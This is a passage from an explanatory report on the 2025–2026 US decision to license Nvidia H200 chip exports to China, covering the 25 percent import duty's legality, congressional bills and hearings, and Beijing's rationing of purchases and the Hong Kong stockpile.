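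The government's net gain is smaller still if Nvidia absorbs the duty, because the duty lowers Nvidia's taxable profit. At the standard federal rate of 21 percent, a $600 million duty could reduce Nvidia's income tax by up to $126 million. Dong points out that states such as California, where Nvidia has its headquarters, could lose tax revenue in the same way.

### Does the tariff solve the legal problem?

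Under the tariff, Nvidia pays the 25 percent to customs as an import duty rather than to BIS as a license fee. ArentFox Schiff suggests that this may be how the government gets its share without breaching the ban on such fees.

Critics want courts to judge the charge by what it does. Dong argues that the duty is still the price of a license and that the government has only changed where it collects the money. The chips enter the United States because BIS requires it, and they owe the duty because they will then be exported. The Congressional Research Service says a court might conclude that the administration was "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", when Section 232 authorizes imposing tariffs to adjust imports.

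Routing H200s through the United States may even have weakened the government's position under the Export Clause. An H200 that leaves an American laboratory for China is clearly an export from a state, while an H20 shipped directly from Taiwan to China arguably was not.

The defense begins with Section 232, which authorizes duties. In 1976 the Supreme Court allowed a president to use it to impose license fees on imports. In February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Court held that a separate law on economic emergencies does not authorize tariffs, and it contrasted that law with Section 232. Supporters can add that the duty depends on a chip's specifications and that some American users might have to pay it. A manufacturer could also avoid it by making the chips in the United States. Courts have traditionally deferred to presidents on such tariffs, although a 2024 Supreme Court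 decision on the powers of federal agencies makes continued deference less certain.

Critics have the stronger case on the tariff's purpose. Trump described the arrangement as allowing the exports while the United States gets "25 percent of the chips in terms of the dollar value", which sounds much more like a charge for permission than an attempt to reduce imports. Critics could still lose in court, because judges could decide that a valid import tariff is not a license fee, whatever the president's motive.

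A court can rule only if someone with a legal right to sue brings a case. Nvidia and AMD pay the duty, but they could lose their licenses if they won, so they have little reason to sue. Dong proposes many other plaintiffs, including Huawei, cloud companies that rent chips to Chinese customers, American AI laboratories and chip buyers whose orders arrive late. Most of these would be harmed by the exports rather than the duty, so they would have to persuade a judge that the government would not have allowed the exports without the payment. Trump's remarks support that argument, but the Congressional Research Service was unsure who would have the right to sue.

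Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware on 14 January, the day Trump signed the proclamation. *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China* (Montgomery, 2026) reports that they wanted company records about the payments and alleged possible conflicts of interest and unlawful agreements with the government. This was the only lawsuit that the service described in March 2026, and it did not challenge the tariff directly.

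### A price on a security control

Some opponents would object to the payment even if it were legal. Export controls exist because certain sales could help a foreign military, and a payment to the Treasury does not make a chip less useful to that military. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House China committee, said the H20 arrangement signaled to China and American allies that US security principles were "negotiable for the right fee", according to Export Compliance Daily. The Progressive Policy Institute, a center-left think tank, argued that officials should decide such cases by impartial analysis and objective security criteria.

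Revenue can distort that analysis, because a government that earns money from each approved sale has a reason to approve more. The sums are small for the Treasury, which takes in more than $5 trillion a year. But a president can point to the payment as a win, and companies learn that offering money may help them get a license. CNAS worried about the precedent and expected chipmakers to push next for permission to export more advanced chips.

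The administration replies that the sale is acceptable in itself and that the public should share in the profit. Trump said that if he was going to allow H20 sales, he wanted Huang to "pay us as a country something". Fortune (2025) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that the H20 raised no national security concerns and called the arrangement a "beta test" that the government might extend to other industries.

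This reply is coherent if officials decide that a sale is safe enough before they ask for money. Nvidia's right to sell the H200 in China is valuable and exists only because the government grants it, and the public bears whatever security risk remains. But officials did not need the payment to justify a sale they would have approved anyway, and if they would otherwise have refused, the payment bought an exception. Trump's "if I'm going to do that" makes the second possibility hard to dismiss. Bessent's argument is also weaker for the H200, which is more than six times as fast as the H20 at arithmetic and is still subject to BIS security conditions.

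An economist might offer a better defense of the share as a tax on a harmful activity. Like a pollution tax, it would discourage some of the activity and make those who profit pay for the damage. For this to work, the rate has to be related to the harm. Trump announced 25 percent before Commerce had completed its findings, and BIS published no estimate of how much an exported chip harms security. The rate is also the same for every buyer, although an H200 in a carmaker's data center probably carries less risk than one in a cloud company that serves thousands of customers.

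## The response in Congress

Members of both parties objected to the H200 decision within days of Trump's post. A year later, Congress had not passed a law about it. Leaders of both chambers had agreed to put three chip bills into the annual defense bill, but none would ban the H200.

The House China committee, led by Republican John Moolenaar, disputed the comparison with Huawei in its letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren wanted Huang to answer questions in public. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a bill that December to prohibit sales of H200s and other advanced AI chips to countries of concern. The committee had not taken it up by late January, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, wanted Congress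 to review each sale instead, and introduced his own bill on 19 December.

Lutnick defended the administration's policy to Congress in February, saying that Nvidia "must live with" the detailed license terms (Khawam 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). Few members of Mast's committee sided with the administration when the committee voted on his bill in January. Of the 45 who took part, 42 supported the bill.

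| Bill | Lead sponsors | Effect on an H200 license for China | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Sen. Jim Banks (R) | Seller must serve American buyers first | Passed the Senate inside the fiscal 2026 defense bill, then dropped |
| SAFE Chips Act | Sens. Pete Ricketts (R) and Chris Coons (D) | Refusal for 30 months | Not in the fiscal 2027 defense package |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Rep. Brian Mast (R), Sen. Jim Banks (R) | 30-day review by Congress | Due to join the fiscal 2027 defense bill |
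| Chip Security Act | Rep. Bill Huizenga (R), Sen. Tom Cotton (R) | Location or inventory checks | Due to join the fiscal 2027 defense bill |
| Cloud Security Act | Reps. Josh Gottheimer (D) and John Moolenaar (R) | None | Not in the fiscal 2027 defense package |

### The GAIN AI Act and the fiscal 2026 defense bill

The GAIN AI Act predates the H200 decision. The bill would have required chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Chipmakers would also have had to fill all outstanding American orders first, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025).

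The effect on H200 licenses would have depended largely on which orders counted. Americans were buying few H200s by late 2025, so Nvidia could probably have filled every order for that chip and still had stock for China. If Blackwell orders had counted too, the backlog could have blocked sales to China for years. The January licensing rule has a similar supply condition, but unlike a statute, the administration can rewrite it without Congress.

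Banks tried to pass the GAIN AI Act through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual bill that sets defense policy. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers attach measures to it that might never get a vote of their own. In September 2025, the House approved its fiscal 2026 version by 231 to 196 without the GAIN AI Act or the Chip Security Act (Akin, *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions*, 2025). The Senate passed its version in October by 77 to 20, with the GAIN AI Act included. Negotiators then had to agree on one text, which gave opponents another chance to remove the act.

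Since September, White House AI adviser David Sacks had been urging Republican senators to drop the GAIN AI Act. In November, White House officials asked members of Congress to reject it. The administration worried that the bill would undermine its strategy of selling American chips worldwide and conflict with recent deals on sales to China, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). Microsoft supported the bill, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips*.

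The negotiators left out the chip export bill. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) broke the news on 3 December, the day Huang met Trump and Republican senators, and five days before Trump approved H200 exports to China. Huang called the decision to leave out the bill "wise", according to Wallstreetcn's *Jensen Huang successfully lobbied* (2025). Senator Banks was still angry at a hearing in December 2026, where he told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill, and was now claiming to support it.

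### The SAFE Chips Act

After that defeat, China hawks turned to the SAFE Chips Act, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. Ricketts and Coons introduced the bill on 4 December 2025. It would have barred the Commerce Department for 30 months from licensing any chip more advanced than those the United States already allowed China to buy. In practice, the limit was the H20, so the bill would have blocked all H200 sales to China.

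Of the five bills, this one would have restricted H200 exports the most. Because it left officials no discretion, supporting it meant voting directly against the decision Trump announced four days after the bill was introduced.

### What the AI OVERWATCH Act would do

Mast's bill has attracted the most attention. The first draft covered every chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). The version the committee approved on 21 January 2026 has higher thresholds for computing power. Khawam thinks the H20 probably falls below them, although a separate test of memory bandwidth might still cover it.

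The January text treats the H200 and AMD's MI325X as "covered" chips, which BIS may license for China after Congress has had time to object. More powerful chips, such as Nvidia's best Blackwells, are "restricted", and BIS must refuse to license them. Any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that reaches the computing thresholds for covered chips is also restricted, even if it is no faster than an H200. This would keep Nvidia from designing another chip like the H20 to fit just under the limits.

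Mast's bill would also cancel every existing license for covered chips to China and freeze new ones. The freeze would end 14 days after the administration gave Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", a plan for keeping the US lead. Officials could not change the chip thresholds for at least 24 months after that. If this version had become law in November 2026, it would have voided the unused part of approvals covering about 880,000 chips.

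It would also loosen some controls. American cloud companies that meet security standards could install chips in most other countries without some of the licenses they now need, as long as they kept ownership and control of the chips.

### How the review would work

An application to sell H200s to a company such as Alibaba would go through these steps:

1. Nvidia applies to BIS, and the agencies decide whether they want to approve the sale.
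2. At least 30 days before issuing the license, the Commerce Department notifies the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. During the summer recess the minimum is 60 days.
3. Members who object introduce a joint resolution to block the sale. Both chambers have to pass it.
4. The resolution goes to the president, who can veto it. To override the veto, opponents need two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes.
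5. If no resolution has become law by the end of the period, BIS can issue the license.

Mast took this procedure from the Arms Export Control Act, under which Congress has reviewed major weapons sales since the 1970s. Its notice period is also 30 days, or 15 for sales to NATO members and some other allies. Khawam reports that members have introduced about 300 resolutions to block arms sales and that none has succeeded. A president who wanted to allow H200 sales could therefore expect Congress to block almost none of them.

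Congress gets most of its influence over arms sales before the formal notice. The State Department usually tells the committees about a planned sale confidentially, 20 to 40 days before that notice. Staff ask for classified briefings and question who will use the weapons. If a committee's chair or senior minority member places a "hold", the department generally waits and negotiates. No statute requires this, but officials go along because they would rather settle objections privately than fight in public, and because Congress might otherwise tighten the law.

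Mast's bill has no such preliminary stage, and Khawam doubts that an administration opposed to the bill would add one voluntarily. Holds have failed even for arms sales. In February 2025 the administration ignored a hold and formally notified Congress of $8 billion in sales to Israel.

The formal notice would still give committees a month's warning before each proposed H200 license is approved. In 2026 the public learned the details of the approvals only in November, after Nvidia had stopped shipping. Members would also have to defend their positions on particular buyers, many of which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

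### Objections and the sponsors' replies

Sacks objected to the bill in January, sharing a post that described it as a limit on Trump's ability "to strategically position the USA favorably against China" and adding "Correct." The post also blamed "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff. Mast replied that the bill built on Trump's own restrictions on the best chips. He wrote that Sacks was free to recommend H200 sales to Trump, but "I advise the opposite." Mast also said that the revised text drew partly on technical help from the administration, which suggests that the White House was less united against the bill than Sacks's posts implied.

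Some critics also argue that the review would intrude on the president's constitutional power over foreign affairs. This is the weakest objection. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and presidents control exports mainly through laws that Congress wrote. A joint resolution also goes to the president for signature, unlike the legislative vetoes that the Supreme Court struck down in 1983. Congress has overruled the executive on technology for China before. The defense act for fiscal 1999 reclassified commercial satellites as defense articles and moved their licensing from the Commerce Department to the State Department.

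Darrell Issa, a California Republican, told the committee that "Congress is not a good regulator" and suggested moving the review to the start of the application process so that it would not hold up chip production. He voted present. The two Republicans who voted no, Andy Barr and Rich McCormick, did not explain their votes at the meeting. The other 42 members voted for the bill.

In the days before that vote, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill online over two days. They used the same phrases, and two of them mistakenly typed a lowercase L in place of the I in "AI". Some said the bill, which a Republican wrote, would let House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries approve chip sales to China. Mast blamed Huang and "paid minions". The matching posts are good evidence of coordination, but nobody has shown who paid for it, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection. According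 to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026), Ohio Republican Warren Davidson told the committee that the campaign had spread "lies and half-truths" for foreign governments and corporate lobbyists.

Khawam argues that a ban on Blackwell chips written into law can outlast the reasons for it, because Congress rarely repeals laws. Khawam would prefer case-by-case review of Blackwell sales, with informal holds and no emergency waiver. But the ban's supporters have a strong answer, since 50 years of review have not blocked a single arms sale.

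The committee was much more divided over the H200. Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, proposed adding a statement that selling the chip to China endangers national security, which the committee rejected along party lines. Meeks said he would have preferred a direct ban but accepted the review as a way to delay sales. Republicans and Democrats could agree to review H200 sales and to ban sales of Blackwells, which Trump was already withholding from China.

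### Bills on location and cloud access

The Chip Security Act, which Huizenga introduced in May 2025, is aimed at smuggling. It would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips, according to the website Legis1. A July 2025 draft from the House Rules Committee, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists several acceptable methods. Someone could inspect the data center periodically, or an American company that controls the chips could certify that none is missing. The chip could also answer a signal from a trusted server at a known location.

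The signal method relies on the speed of light, which is about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber. If the server gets a reply over fiber 10 milliseconds after sending its signal, the signal and reply together traveled at most about 2,000 kilometers, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometers of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but can't make it look closer than it is.

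This would help officials notice that a chip sold to Malaysia had gone to China. It would do much less about H200s that BIS has licensed for China, because those chips are supposed to be there. It also would not change how BIS decides whether to grant a license.

Few lawmakers have opposed the idea. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026. Legis1 gives the vote as 42 to 0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote. The Bloomberg article also says the effort had become more urgent a week earlier, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. On 30 November, Nvidia took a step in the same direction by announcing that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence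 software, which can track chips for government audits.

Gottheimer and Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act on 26 June 2026. It deals with Chinese customers who rent American chips they can't buy. Cloud companies could voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, and Gottheimer said the bill would give them "the legal clarity they need", according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). It would not affect H200 licenses. It is also a mild measure, because companies could choose not to report their own paying customers. BIS went much further in November, when it began requiring licenses for large data centers that serve Chinese companies. Moolenaar called that rule an "important step" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

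### What Congress did without a new law

Committees can already question executives and officials, demand documents, issue subpoenas and obtain export-license records. On 19 November 2026 Mast used powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish information on Nvidia's and AMD's applications to sell AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee called it the most detailed disclosure in the act's history. Nvidia had told investors two days earlier that it was no longer shipping the chips, so the disclosure did not cause the halt.

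House investigators questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December. Two days later he testified at a public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee, which Warren had requested a year earlier. He had by then returned as chief executive after a brief absence. Senators asked about smuggling, Nvidia's sales to the Singapore company Megaspeed, and Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren accused Huang of raising profits by putting national security at risk. Huang said that Nvidia had followed the export controls, but conceded that people were smuggling computers containing its chips into China.

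Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all documents on these matters. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee also authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Lutnick's testimony matters more for the H200 than Huang's because the Commerce Department approves the licenses.

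None of these powers lets a committee stop a license. They can make an approval embarrassing, and they give lawmakers evidence for a bill.

### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

In July 2026 senators put the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act into a package of amendments to their version of the next defense bill. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of foreign chipmaking equipment in China. Members of both parties who wanted to deny China AI chips and chipmaking equipment had made the three bills their top priorities, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office. The Chinese government condemned the measures as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

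The defense bill then met opposition unrelated to chips. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version because of Trump's war in Iran. The House passed its own version 216 to 212, with most Democrats opposed for the same reason, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). House Republicans also planned to attach a disputed voter-identification bill. Many Democrats who wanted tighter chip controls therefore voted against the defense bill.

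In September, Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that the two companies used the delay to lobby the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions. In November, former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt (2026) argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that the controls would harm the American chip industry and did not belong in a defense bill.

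Before then, broad criticism had not produced a statute, largely because a few people could block one. A separate bill needed time on the House floor, and in January majority leader Steve Scalise had not taken a position on Mast's bill. Trump could also veto a separate bill, and few Republicans wanted to vote openly against his decision on the H200. A defense amendment needed the agreement of the committee chairmen responsible for the subject. A committee vote of 42 to 2 did not remove any of these obstacles.

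The Megaspeed affair changed the politics of chip export controls in Congress. By late November many Republicans expected a bill to tighten the controls, possibly with enough votes to override a veto, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. Kevin Cramer, a Republican on the Banking Committee, predicted that "Chairman Elizabeth Warren" and several Republicans would pursue Nvidia even if other Republicans lost interest. On 3 December Tim Scott backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

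Scott's approval was the last the sponsors needed to add all three bills to the final defense package, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Both chambers still had to pass the package, and Trump had to sign it or Congress had to override his veto. Putting the controls in the defense bill makes them harder to veto, because Trump would also have to reject a year's defense policy.

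Negotiators had not released the final text by 4 December, so it was unclear whether they had kept the clause canceling existing licenses. Under the terms Faisal describes, BIS could not license Blackwell-class chips for China for at least 18 months, compared with two years in the version Mast's committee approved in January. BIS could still license H200s after giving Congress 30 days to object.

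## Beijing's limits on buying the H200

While Congress debated whether to restrict H200 exports, the Chinese government was already keeping most of the chips out. It never published a rule about them, and most of what outsiders know about its policy comes from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, Bloomberg, the Financial Times and the technology news site The Information.

Chinese officials said very little on the record. On 9 December 2025, the day after Trump's post, a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry whether China would allow purchases of the H200 and whether the two countries' leaders had discussed the decision. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered neither question (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on December 9, 2025*, 2025).

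### Proposals in December 2025

The same day, the Financial Times reported that regulators were looking for ways to permit limited access. Companies would probably have to apply to buy H200s and explain why Chinese suppliers could not meet their needs, according to Firstpost's *China to keep an eye on what Nvidia sells* (2025). Officials were also considering tighter customs checks, a ban on public-sector purchases, and energy subsidies for data centers that used Chinese chips.

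On 10 December, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and its economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), called in Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and asked how many H200s they wanted. The Information first reported this, and Tom's Hardware summarized the story in *China holds 'emergency meetings' to discuss Nvidia H200 purchases*. One proposal would have limited each company's Nvidia purchases in proportion to the Chinese accelerators it was buying. Another would have kept H200s out of sensitive industries such as finance and energy.

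Officials planned to convey their decision through "window guidance", informal instructions that regulators give companies in private. This practice leaves no public text, and it lets the government change a policy without acknowledging that it existed. According to Geopolitechs' *To Buy or Not to Buy?*, officials saw any purchases as a temporary way to ease the shortage of training chips and believed they must not weaken the long-term goal of self-sufficiency.

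On 12 December, White House adviser David Sacks said that China was rejecting the chips. He was citing news reports, according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025), so his statement adds little to this evidence. Meanwhile, Reuters' sources said Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s by the end of the month, about three times what Nvidia had in stock.

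### A block and an approval in January 2026

In early January Huang described Chinese demand as "quite high" and said Nvidia had restarted its supply chain. On 7 January The Information reported that the Chinese government had asked some companies to pause their orders (Carroll 2026, *Nvidia’s chips are back in China?*). But Bloomberg's sources that month expected Beijing to allow purchases for commercial use, with conditions, and said that Alibaba and ByteDance each wanted more than 200,000 chips (Tom's Hardware, *China expected to approve H200 imports in early 2026, report claims*).

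The government then became stricter. On 13 January, the day BIS released its licensing rule, Chinese officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy H200s unless necessary. That week, customs authorities told customs agents that the chips could not enter the country. *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*, in The Standard, attributes both accounts to people who spoke to Reuters, one of whom called the instructions "basically a ban for now". The Information reported that officials would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as research with universities. Officials gave no reasons and did not say how long the block would last.

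By 16 January some suppliers of H200 parts had paused production, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Reuters. They had been working around the clock because Nvidia expected more than a million Chinese orders and hoped to ship as early as March.

Less than two weeks later, Beijing seemed to have reversed the policy. On 28 January, while Huang was visiting China, three people told Reuters that the government had approved the first imports. Two said that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent could buy more than 400,000 H200s in total and that other companies were waiting for later approvals, according to TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026). When a reporter asked Guo to confirm this the next day, Guo referred the question to "the relevant Chinese authorities", according to LongPort, and those authorities did not comment.

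Huang disputed the story in an interview in Taiwan, saying that Nvidia had received no formal orders and that the Chinese government might still be reviewing the details (Yang, 2026, *China has finally released the first batch*). Both accounts could be true if officials had approved a quantity but attached conditions that the companies had not yet accepted. The Emerging Technology Observatory supports this reading. It describes the approvals as restrictive and says that customers had not turned them into purchase orders and that officials were still considering a quota of Chinese chips for each H200 order.

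Washington also caused some of the delay. By early February the State Department was pushing for tighter conditions and a security review before the United States issued licenses. A Chinese company that accepted Beijing's terms that month might still have had no American license covering its purchase.

### From the May summit to the first deliveries

The January approvals led to no deliveries that spring. When Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May, the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but Nvidia had not delivered any, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said that month that the company was "uncertain whether any imports will be allowed into the country", and the summit did not settle the question.

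On 8 July The Information reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, the AI developer DeepSeek and others that they could buy a limited number of H200s, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026) adds that this was less than half of what the companies had requested early in the year. It was also less than half of the 400,000 that officials had reportedly approved in January. The companies could use the chips only for training and only on public data.

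A second news organization confirmed part of this through a separate source, who said the government planned to let selected companies, including Alibaba, buy limited numbers of H200s (Feng, 2026, *Game-changer?*). The Chinese embassy in Washington did not confirm the plan. Its spokesman, Liu Chang, said that China's position had been consistent and that it opposed the "weaponisation" of technology (The Straits Times, 2026, *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*).

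Some chips had arrived by mid-July, though BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the number was "trivial". On 18 August, the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks and that a few other companies could soon get similar amounts. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) says the Financial Times had two sources.

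It was unclear where these chips ended up. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* reports that the government wanted companies to keep the hardware in Hong Kong. In November, however, three people told Reuters that China had let some H200s in, so at least some of the August deliveries probably reached the mainland.

A delivery of 10,000 chips is small for companies as large as ByteDance and Tencent, but each could train a large model with its new chips. In the earlier example, a cluster of 10,000 chips finished a training run in about five months. The two companies still could not match American competitors, since a single data center can hold more than 400,000 of Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips.

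### How the rationing worked

The NDRC had the most authority over purchases. It had to approve each one separately, including orders for complete servers, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules*. The industry ministry helped design the limits, and customs officers enforced them at the border.

A company such as Tencent therefore needed permission from two governments. BIS had to license the export, and Tencent had to tell Chinese officials how many H200s it wanted, what it would do with them and why a Chinese chip would not be good enough. It could then order from Nvidia or through an approved distributor such as the computer maker Lenovo. *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* (Goel, 2026) reports that Lenovo told customers in August that they could order H200 products again, but they still needed the NDRC's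 approval.

Officials reserved inference for Chinese chips partly because those chips could already do much of it. Training is harder to move to Chinese chips. According to a commentary translated in ChinaTalk's *H200s Sale*, developers have trouble combining Nvidia and Chinese chips in one training cluster, but they can run a finished model on either. Inference occupied 57.6 percent of the accelerators in Chinese data centers in 2024 and training 33 percent, according to the same commentary. By keeping Nvidia out of inference, the government could give Chinese chipmakers the larger part of the market and still let its best laboratories train on better hardware.

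This condition would be hard to enforce because a company can switch an H200 from training to answering users' questions in minutes. The limit to public data would also be hard to enforce. Under that limit, ByteDance could use its H200s to train a language model on web pages, but not to train a recommendation system on its Chinese users' viewing history.

The Financial Times also reported that Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland, again to support Chinese chipmakers. According to the newspaper, the US licenses allowed each company up to 100,000 chips. ByteDance and Tencent each received 10,000. Regulators told companies they could ship H200s to Hong Kong, which is part of China but has its own customs border, and use them there. Mainland data centers would still have to buy mostly Chinese hardware.

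In theory, a company could train a model in Hong Kong, copy the weights to the mainland and run the model there on Huawei's chips. Hong Kong was also the most practical place outside the mainland for this training, because the United States kept its presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centers in other countries.

But Hong Kong has few data centers and little spare power. At up to 700 watts each, 90,000 H200s would need up to 63 megawatts, not counting cooling or the rest of the servers. Several companies could not all find that much capacity there quickly. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* says in its headline that most of the licensed chips have to stay in a city that "can't power them". Permission to use the chips in Hong Kong was therefore worth much less than permission to bring them into the mainland.

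### The Hong Kong stockpile and Chinese prices

Two people told Reuters that by November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). One person said that several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 in the previous few months. The government had still not approved large-scale imports. Even if it had admitted all 200,000 chips mentioned in July, about 400,000 would have stayed in Hong Kong.

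The figure of 600,000 is plausible but uncertain. The Financial Times reported in August that Nvidia held about 500,000 H200s, mainly for Chinese customers, and the two figures probably cover mostly the same chips. At $27,000 each, 600,000 would be worth about $16 billion, nearly seven times the licensed China sales that Nvidia booked in its October quarter, so Nvidia probably still owned most of them. If it had brought them all through American customs at that value, it would have owed about $4 billion in duty on chips that Beijing had not agreed to admit, a large risk even for Nvidia.

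While these chips sat in Hong Kong, prices on the mainland rose. At the end of October a seller there offered an eight-chip H200 server for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier, one person told Reuters. Servers with the banned Blackwell chips were offered for more than 20 million yuan. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) also gives the result of a university tender on 21 October for two H200 cards. The table converts the prices at seven yuan to the dollar.

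| H200 price | Yuan per chip | Dollars per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Reported price in Chinese companies' orders to Nvidia, December 2025 | about 189,000 | about 27,000 |
| University tender, October 2026 | 437,350 | about 62,000 |
| Eight-chip server on the mainland, October 2026 | more than 750,000 | more than 107,000 |

The server price is the least reliable of the three because it was an asking price and also covered the processors, memory and networking equipment around the chips. Memory was scarce worldwide in 2026, which may explain part of the increase. The tender is better evidence because a buyer selected the offer, though only for two cards. This buyer still faced a price more than twice what large companies had expected to pay Nvidia.

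These prices attract smugglers and middlemen. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of H200s had entered China through intermediaries and indirect routes. The Standard's *ByteDance, Alibaba keen to order Nvidia H200 chips after Trump green light* reports that by December 2025 Reuters had reviewed more than 100 tenders and academic papers and found that leading universities, data-center companies and organizations linked to the military had tried to buy H200s on the gray market. By limiting legal imports, Beijing probably pushed more of these buyers toward sellers whom neither government supervises.

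The large internet companies also looked for a legal substitute. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful than the H200 and comply with US export limits. The order's list price was more than $35 billion, or roughly $11,700 per card. An order does not guarantee that Beijing will admit the cards, as Nvidia learned with the H20. If Beijing admits that many, Chinese chipmakers could lose some of the inference work that the H200 limits were meant to protect.

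### What Chinese companies wanted

ByteDance and Alibaba asked Nvidia about the H200 within two days of Trump's announcement. They wanted to place large orders if Beijing agreed. Zhang Yuchun, a manager at the Chinese cloud company SuperCloud, expected the leading companies to buy a lot, "although in a low key manner".

Chinese customers had practical reasons to want the H200. An industry analyst quoted in ChinaTalk's translations said that they had built their models to run on Hopper chips, so they could use the H200 at once. Even Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips would have required them to rewrite much of their low-level software. An employee of a Chinese cloud provider told the business magazine Caixin that Chinese chips only matched the H20, according to Geopolitechs. That assessment is harsher than the specifications of Huawei's 910C justify, but it may fairly describe the performance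 the company got from Chinese chips after software problems.

The same employee expected companies to buy both kinds of chip and was not worried about becoming dependent on Nvidia. The employee said China had once imported all its computers and later learned to make them.

The government wants the whole industry to switch to Huawei's chips, but each company has a reason to keep buying Nvidia's and let others switch first. A company that moves its training to Huawei's chips has to spend months fixing software, and its competitors can later use the improved software without having done the work. The government can limit every company's imports at once so that none falls behind the others.

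Some companies had interests on both sides of this conflict. Alibaba wanted H200s but had also introduced its own AI chip, the Zhenwu 810E, which would face less competition from Nvidia if imports stayed low. ByteDance was one of the first two companies reported to receive H200s and also accounted for more than half the orders of the Chinese chipmaker Cambricon, according to a ChinaTalk commentary. Smaller companies needed less computing power and so had less to lose. *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, from MERICS, a German research institute on China, says they were moving to Chinese chips.

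### Why Beijing limited the imports

Beijing's wish to protect demand for Chinese chips explains most of the reported measures, including approving each purchase separately, reserving inference for domestic chips and the proposed quotas. In December 2025 the state newspaper *Economic Daily* promoted Chinese AI chips, writing that they were becoming more than an emergency substitute and were already on official procurement lists, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory.

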